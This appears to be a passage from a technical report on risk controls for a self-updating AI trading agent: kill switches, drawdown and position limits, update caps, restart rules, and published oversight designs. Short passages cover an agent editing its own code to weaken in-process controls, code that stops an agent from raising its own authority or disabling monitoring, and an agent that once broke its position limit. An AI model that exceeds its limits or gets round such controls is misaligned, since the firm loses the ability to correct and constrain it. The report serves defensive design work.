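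Orseau and Armstrong noted that halts announced in advance may need a completely different solution from unplanned ones. Before an exchange holiday or scheduled maintenance, the firm wants the agent to reduce positions that nobody will be able to adjust during the halt. The simplest solution for a trading agent is to include the calendar in its inputs and treat the closure as part of the market.

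### Conditions for restart

RTS 6 asks for trading to resume in a timely way where appropriate, which is sensible because a long halt leaves hedges unattended. It is still safer to require a positive decision to restart than to let a halt expire. Before lifting a full halt, the risk function should confirm that:

- the firm can reproduce the fault in its test environment, and the repair removes it
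- the firm's records of positions and open orders match those of the exchange and the broker
- the version about to trade has the approved hash, and its memory and running averages contain no data from the fault
- the training data treats the period of the halt correctly
- someone who did not write the repair has approved it

The first condition should cover more than the exact fault, as Knight's history shows. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but, according to the SEC, did not ask whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from any system. The router failed ten months later.

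If the investigation of a halt for losses finds no fault, the agent may simply have been unlucky, and the firm can restart the validated version at a tenth of its usual size, then increase that in steps. The firm should not grant a fresh $10 million loss allowance at every restart, because an agent with no skill that gets three of them will eventually lose $30 million.

Two halts are much stronger evidence than one that the agent has no skill. In the earlier calculation, hitting the $10 million loss limit within a year raised the chance of no skill from 20% to 47%. If the firm restarts the same agent at full size and it loses another $10 million within a year, the chance rises to about 75%. At that point, the firm can reasonably retire the strategy or put a new version through the full tests.

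### Market-wide kill switches

Each of these overrides belongs to a single firm. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets might also need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She listed this among the questions that simulation work with the BIS and the Bundesbank could explore. Headlines such as Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* are accurate, but the Bank was describing research and had not proposed a rule.

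Exchanges already have circuit breakers that respond to prices. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 pauses share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% can pause it again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. These rules apply to everyone, are easy to check, and don't require anyone to know why prices fell.

The condition for triggering an AI switch would be much harder to meet, because someone would have to establish within minutes that faulty models were responsible. As Hall points out about model failure, an observer may be unable to tell whether a model has broken or has found something real. The RTS 6 requirement that each firm know which of its algorithms sent an order would help. But an algorithm's label does not show whether it learns, and a person may be carrying out an agent's advice by hand.

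Switching off only the AI agents could also deepen a fall in prices. Suppose $750 million of sales would normally lower a price by 3%, and agents supply 40% of the buying interest. With only the other 60% left, the same sales would lower the price by 3% / 0.6, or 5%. The agents' open positions would remain, and their firms would all have to hedge those positions by other means at the same time.

Traders may also rush to sell before a switch takes effect, so a badly chosen trigger can speed up the selling it was meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in four trading days, and regulators suspended it. Critics blamed the small gap between the thresholds, which gave investors a reason to sell as soon as the first pause ended.

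The best argument for new halt rules is that a pause may not help machines the way it helps people. Traders can use 15 minutes to check the news and reconsider, but an agent with a faulty policy will send much the same orders when trading resumes, unless its firm intervenes during the pause. Price limits also miss damage that builds up slowly or stays within one bond market.

The authorities have grown more concerned during the year. In January, MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach", Computer Weekly reported. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* said that risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly, and that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agentic AI in payments and markets. In November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*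 (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a new warning from Hall that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Later that month, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the Financial Policy Committee had examined how markets might behave when many agents respond to similar information.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA told MPs in October it was not asking for new powers over AI for now. The regulator also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will cover significant AI failures and near-misses. Those reports could provide a record of how agents fail and how long firms take to stop them, which a market-wide switch currently lacks.

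If regulators do want a common response, the mildest step of the ladder, an order to freeze updates, looks best. It would stop agents from learning from prices made in a panic, without forcing anybody to sell or taking buyers out of the market. Regulators could also temporarily cap how fast each agent may trade. A market-wide order to close positions would be the worst choice, since it would make every firm sell together, as in August 2007.

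## A complete specification for one agent, and how its controls interact

Papers on trading agents often mention position limits and kill switches, but as Xia and colleagues point out, they rarely specify them in reproducible detail. A usable specification states what the firm measures for each control, what happens at the threshold and who is responsible. Listing the controls together makes it easier to see where they interfere with each other.

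### The specification

Every threshold below is illustrative. "Usual" positions are $40 million long in bond futures and $20 million short in oil futures, as held by the validated version. The model owner is the person responsible for the updater.

| Control | Quantity measured | Threshold (illustrative) | Reason for the number | Automatic action | Person responsible | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
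| Reward | Mean-variance reward, from the firm's accounts | Risk aversion of 0.1 | Makes the usual positions the best ones | Refuse edits by the agent or updater | Risk function | Hash of the reward code, daily rewards |
| Speed cap | KL divergence of each update | 0.00125 | 20 updates in one direction just reach the distance cap | Shrink the update | Model owner | Weights before and after |
| Distance cap | KL divergence from the validated version, average and worst test market | 0.5, or 10% in position size | The firm's definition of a material change | Reject the update, freeze learning, call the risk manager | Risk manager | Positions on every test market |
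| Volatility scaling | Variance, with a decay factor of 0.94 | Any rise above the validation level | Keeps the size close to the mean-variance best | Shrink all positions together | Risk function | Daily estimate and scale |
| Data alarm | Errors in volatility forecasts, PSI of inputs | One false alarm a year, PSI of 0.1 | A freeze costs little | Freeze learning | Risk manager | Data from two sources |
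| Cost and order alarms | CUSUM of daily costs and order counts | One false alarm a year each | Detects a 40% rise in costs in about 21 days | Freeze learning | Risk manager | Every order and its cost |
| Retraining | Time, confirmed alarms | One candidate a quarter, on a random date | Retraining more often may not repay its cost | Train a candidate, without deploying it | Model owner | Training data, all candidates |
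| Acceptance | Expected shortfall on test markets | 15% above the validated version, or $1.64 million | Borrowed from EU banking rules | Reject the candidate | A tester who did not build it | All results, including failures |
| Order limits | Price, order value, evening total per contract | 1% from last trade, $5 million, $15 million | Room for normal trades | Reject the order | Risk function | Rejected orders and reasons |
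| Position limit | Filled positions plus open orders | 1.5 times usual | A risk the firm could accept every day | Reject the order | Risk function | Requested and actual positions |
| Half size | Drawdown, estimated volatility | $10 million, 16% a year | A working agent hits the drawdown limit every 2.2 years; the updater's tests stop at 16% | Halve targets and limits | Risk manager | Broker's statement |
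| Close positions only | Drawdown, one-day loss | $15 million, $2.5 million | Every 8 years for a working agent; four standard deviations | Allow only orders that reduce portfolio risk | Risk manager | Broker's statement |
| Kill function | Orders the policy did not choose, mismatched positions | Any | Neither should ever happen | Block new orders, then cancel open ones | Any trader or risk manager | Time from decision to last cancellation |

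The volatility scaling rule is:

position = policy's target × min(1, variance at validation / current variance)

A firm would replace the inputs with its own figures before it adjusted the thresholds. The inputs are the agent's volatility, Sharpe ratio and trading costs, how much the agent randomises its positions, how long people take to react, and how many false alarms and how large a loss the firm can tolerate. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 instead of 1, for example, a working agent would hit the $10 million drawdown limit every 1.4 years on average. If the firm could notice a problem and decide what to do within 10 days instead of 20, it could raise the speed cap to 0.005.

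The records in the last column also support the yearly validation report that RTS 6 requires. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, said it would request this report from some investment firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026.

### One episode, day by day

Suppose the agent's nightly updates have already made its positions 5% larger than the validated version's. On day 1, the annual volatility of the usual positions doubles from 10% to 20%. For two weeks the turmoil happens to favour the agent, because bonds rise and oil falls. Each evening's update therefore enlarges the policy's positions by the most the speed cap allows, 0.5% of their usual size. (These numbers are illustrative too, and assume that squared daily moves equal their average until day 15.)

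| Day | Event | Policy's size, compared with validated version | Estimated volatility | Total positions that evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calm market | +5% | 10.0% | $63.0 million |
| 1 | Volatility doubles | +5.5% | 10.9% | $53.6 million |
| 5 | Volatility forecasts are clearly too low | +7.5% | 13.4% | $35.9 million |
| 10 | Policy reaches the distance cap | +10% | 15.4% | $27.7 million |
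| 11 | Data alarm sounds, cap rejects an update, learning freezes | +10% | 15.8% | $26.6 million |
| 12 | Estimated volatility passes 16%, half size begins | +10% | 16.0% | $12.8 million |
| 15 | Market reverses | +10% | 21.8% | $7.0 million |

The policy outputs increasingly large positions, but the scaling rule shrinks them much faster than they grow. The first ten updates each have a KL divergence of only 0.00125, which adds up to 0.0125. Because all ten move the policy in the same direction, its divergence from the validated version rises from 0.125 to 0.5.

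By day 5, squared price moves average four times the agent's forecast, and the data alarm sounds on day 11. The updater has already calculated that evening's change, which would make the policy's positions 10.5% larger than the validated version's, so the distance cap rejects it. Learning then freezes. The risk manager finds the same prices in a second data source and equally bad forecasts from the frozen copy. The market has therefore changed, and the updates did not cause the forecast errors.

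The reversal on day 15 is a move of three standard deviations. With its usual positions, the agent would have lost $3.78 million, but it holds about a fifth of those positions and so loses $0.76 million.

On day 30, the model owner trains candidate A on the last 60 days of data, half of them from after the shock. It overfits to the lucky fortnight. In the crisis markets it takes positions 60% larger than the validated version's, with an expected shortfall of $2.3 million, so it fails. Candidate B trains on five years of data and a reserved share of past crises. The tester adds new crisis markets before testing B. B's expected shortfall is $1.5 million, and it passes on day 40. Shadow running and the small-scale trial take another 80 days, so it reaches full limits after day 120.

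### The same episode without the distance cap

If the firm removes only the distance cap, almost nothing changes, because the speed cap has kept each update small and the data alarm still stops learning on day 11. That day's update goes through before learning stops, so the policy's positions end up 10.5% larger than the validated version's instead of 10% larger. The loss on day 15 rises by less than $4,000.

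The distance cap matters much more if the data alarm fails. Suppose a filter in the price feed discards large moves as errors, so measured volatility stays near 10%. The scaling rule, the data alarm and the volatility trigger for half size all depend on that feed, so they fail together. The scaling rule leaves positions unchanged, and neither the alarm nor the trigger fires.

| Day | With the distance cap | Without it |
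|---|---|---|
| 11 | Cap rejects the update, freezes learning and calls the risk manager | Update goes through |
| 12 | Risk manager finds the feed fault and sales begin | Positions reach $66.6 million |
| 14 | Positions are down to $12.1 million | Positions reach $67.2 million |
| 15 | Agent loses $0.76 million | Agent loses $4.23 million |

The cap helps because it measures the policy on stored test markets, which the faulty feed cannot affect. Without it, the agent keeps trading at full size until the loss on day 15 triggers the one-day limit, which uses the broker's figures.

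The firm could also compare the volatility of its broker-reported daily profits with the volatility the agent expects. At the usual size, the standard deviation of those profits would have doubled. Buying a second data feed is less useful if both vendors get their prices from the same source, so the firm has to trace where each control's data comes from.

### Where the controls conflict

The speed cap slows useful corrections as well as harmful changes. Suppose the usual oil position starts losing an average of $10,000 a day. Even if the agent detects this at once, it can cut the position by only 0.5% a day, and the distance cap stops the cuts after 20 days, when they total 10%. By the time a new version takes over on day 120, the position has lost about $1.1 million. The firm could allow faster cuts than increases, provided each cut lowers the estimated risk of the whole portfolio. Without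 that condition, the agent might quickly remove a hedge.

Retraining also weakens the distance cap, because each newly validated version becomes the reference point for measuring later change. If four quarterly versions in a row are each 10% larger than the one before, the policy ends the year 46% larger without breaching its cap. The firm can prevent this by also measuring each candidate against the version in last year's validation report, with a separate limit of perhaps 20%.

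A simulation shows how a moving reference point can defeat a market-wide control. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how three language models responded to a fake headline, then simulated hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. US exchanges pause trading in a large company's stock if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. In 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, prices fell sharply but this pause never started. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price.

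The same experiments showed how one loss control can defeat another. A large sale from outside the group lowered the price by 9.2% with no agents present, and by 17.3% with 400 agents that copied the DeepSeek model's decisions. A rule that stopped each agent from trading after a 3% loss removed the extra fall. But with a stop-loss that sold at the same threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because the first sales triggered other agents' stop-losses. Another control froze new orders after a sharp fall, but the stop-loss sales bypassed it, and the market collapsed in all 150 runs of the outside sale.

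That market had one asset and very simple, identical agents, so it probably exaggerates the danger. It still supports having "close positions only" restrict new trades while a separate rule sets the pace of any sales. The order freeze also has a drawback, because it halted the same 400 agents an average of 0.6 times in a calm hour. A looser threshold reduced this to 0.2.

A full halt also removes evidence the firm needs to judge whether the agent has recovered. The firm can still calculate what the agent's positions would have earned, but without orders it cannot observe actual prices and costs. Trading at a tenth of the usual size keeps much of this evidence, except on price impact. With the trial costs assumed earlier, a 40% increase in costs is 2.2 standard errors after 20 days. Evidence about skill builds at about the same rate as at full size, because the Sharpe ratio is largely unaffected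 by position size.

Two controls can also respond to the same event. If volatility settles at 20%, the scaling rule cuts the policy's positions to a quarter, and the half-size rule halves them again. This leaves the agent with about 14% of the usual positions when 25% would be best, which costs about $250,000 a year on the mean-variance score. The extra protection is cheap for a few months, but the firm should end the extra halving once a new version has passed tests at the higher volatility.

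### Published designs

*The Agentic Regulator*, by Kurshan and colleagues, divides oversight into four layers according to who runs them. In the first layer, modules running alongside each model can restrict or isolate it within milliseconds. In the other three, the firm combines data from all its models, regulators look for patterns across firms, and independent auditors check the system. This specification covers only the parts a single firm can run.

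The paper also calls for backup controls with separate logic and data, which would address the shared-feed failure. But it places the first layer's modules in the same running program as the model, which is a poor place for a binding limit if the agent can edit its own code. Some of the proposed modules are themselves AI agents, so the firm would have to validate changes to its controls as well as to its trading agent.

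Kurshan and colleagues did not simulate the framework, although the abstract says that a case study shows the layers isolating harmful behaviour in real time. The case study takes earlier simulations of spoofing and explains where their detectors might fit. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) also proposes four layers, but they describe the agent's own work: taking in data, reasoning, forming a strategy, and executing it under controls. Neither design gives thresholds that a firm could test.

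A web page titled *Example* gives thresholds for an AI trading system. The page has no named author or date, and it describes a worked exercise with no record of live use. The system cuts its positions by half after a daily loss of $100,000, stops opening new ones at $300,000, and closes all positions at $500,000. It also limits each instrument to $10 million. Learned models produce signals, and fixed code turns them into trades. A separate team writes the program that checks the limits.

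These numbers would not suit the example agent, which loses more than $500,000 on about one day in five when it is working normally. The page is also inconsistent about its $2 million drawdown limit, which triggers a review in one place and a shutdown in another. The signal, risk and market-regime models in the page's design all depend on one validated price feed. The validator rejects suspiciously large price jumps, so a real crash could look like bad data, though the system raises an alert in that case and shuts down if the feed fails.

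*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) is the closest published match to a full specification, and the system it describes has been run. A language-model agent trades a practice account at live market prices and revises its own strategies every night. A table lists who proposes and who checks each kind of action. The agent may change a strategy's reasoning and trading rules, but code prevents it from giving itself more authority or switching off monitoring. If the account's drawdown passes a limit, the agent can keep trading but needs human approval for its revisions. The account never reached that limit, so this control remains untested in use.

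For two and a half weeks, a person had to approve each revision from the nightly review. The median decision took 8.8 hours, and the person rejected two of six proposals because he disagreed with the agent about the market. For the next five weeks, 56 revisions took effect automatically within about two minutes each, and the code checks rejected none. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added in that period, typically after eight days. An 8.8-hour wait would usually not delay the example agent's trading, because it updates in the evening and does not trade until the next evening.

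Zhang describes controls that were not working. One strategy's position caps were written as percentages but read as decimals, so they could never take effect. The agent found the error, and the operator approved the repair. In another case, four strategies were marked as drafts for days, so nobody was monitoring their stop-losses, although the screens looked normal. A firm should therefore test its controls as well as its agent, for example by sending an oversized order to a test copy of the gateway every morning and confirming that it is rejected.

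The operator was also an author, the account held no real money, and the two periods had different market conditions, so the study cannot show which approval method was safer. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports similarly good but incomplete compliance among four agents. They kept 97.5% of losses within their declared budgets, but one agent once exceeded its limit of five simultaneous positions. A gateway that enforced the limit would have rejected the sixth position.

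### The case for not learning live

A firm can avoid many of these conflicts by using machine learning to find signals and a fixed algorithm to trade them. For the example agent, a model would forecast the profit on each contract, and people would approve a new version every quarter. Ordinary code would set each position from the forecast and the current variance, within the usual limits. The variance estimate could still change every night, because its formula is fixed.

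This design no longer needs a speed cap or learning freezes, and the live system cannot learn the wrong behavior from halts. A nightly comparison of live and approved parameters works again, and the order code cannot learn to spoof because it is fixed.

Some trading firms have already worked in much this way. In 2022, the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, studied a sample of high-frequency firms for its report *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*. Between 80% and 100% of the firms' share and futures algorithms had a machine-learning component, which mostly predicted prices from hundreds or thousands of inputs. People had coded the actions to take on those predictions. The AFM found no reinforcement learning in these algorithms, though most firms thought it might become useful.

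That evidence is four years old and does not represent all high-frequency trading. AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) surveyed 323 institutions, and proprietary traders also reported using AI to optimise strategies. The regulator remains concerned about live learning, and its *AI in Capital Markets* lists harm from self-learning algorithms among the risks in executing trades.

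Even when the trading code is fixed, updating a model's weights can change how the algorithm behaves, so a firm still has to test each new version. The firms in the 2022 study made such updates regularly. Other traders can also distort a forecast with false orders, and the fixed code will act on the distorted forecast. Ordinary code can also contain faults, as it did at Knight.

For the example agent, the frozen design looks better, because the caps that make live learning safer also remove most of the value of learning live. If the expected profit on the usual positions rises from $10 million to $11 million a year, the best position size is 10% larger. An agent that adjusts immediately scores 6.05 under the mean-variance reward, while one that stays at the old size scores 6.00. The difference is worth $50,000 a year, a small return for the extra monitoring. Changing which contracts the agent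 trades could be worth more, but its profits are too noisy to show quickly which changes are right.

The frozen design cannot adapt quickly or learn how orders affect later prices and costs. These limits matter more for a market maker than for the example agent. With 5,000 independent trades a day, a market maker would see a fall in average profit of 0.05 standard deviations per trade as a change of about 3.5 standard errors after one day. The example agent would need years to gather evidence that strong. Live learning makes most sense where feedback arrives as quickly as it does for a market maker. Even then, the firm can restrict it to a few settings, such as the gap between buying and selling prices, within a range it has tested in advance.
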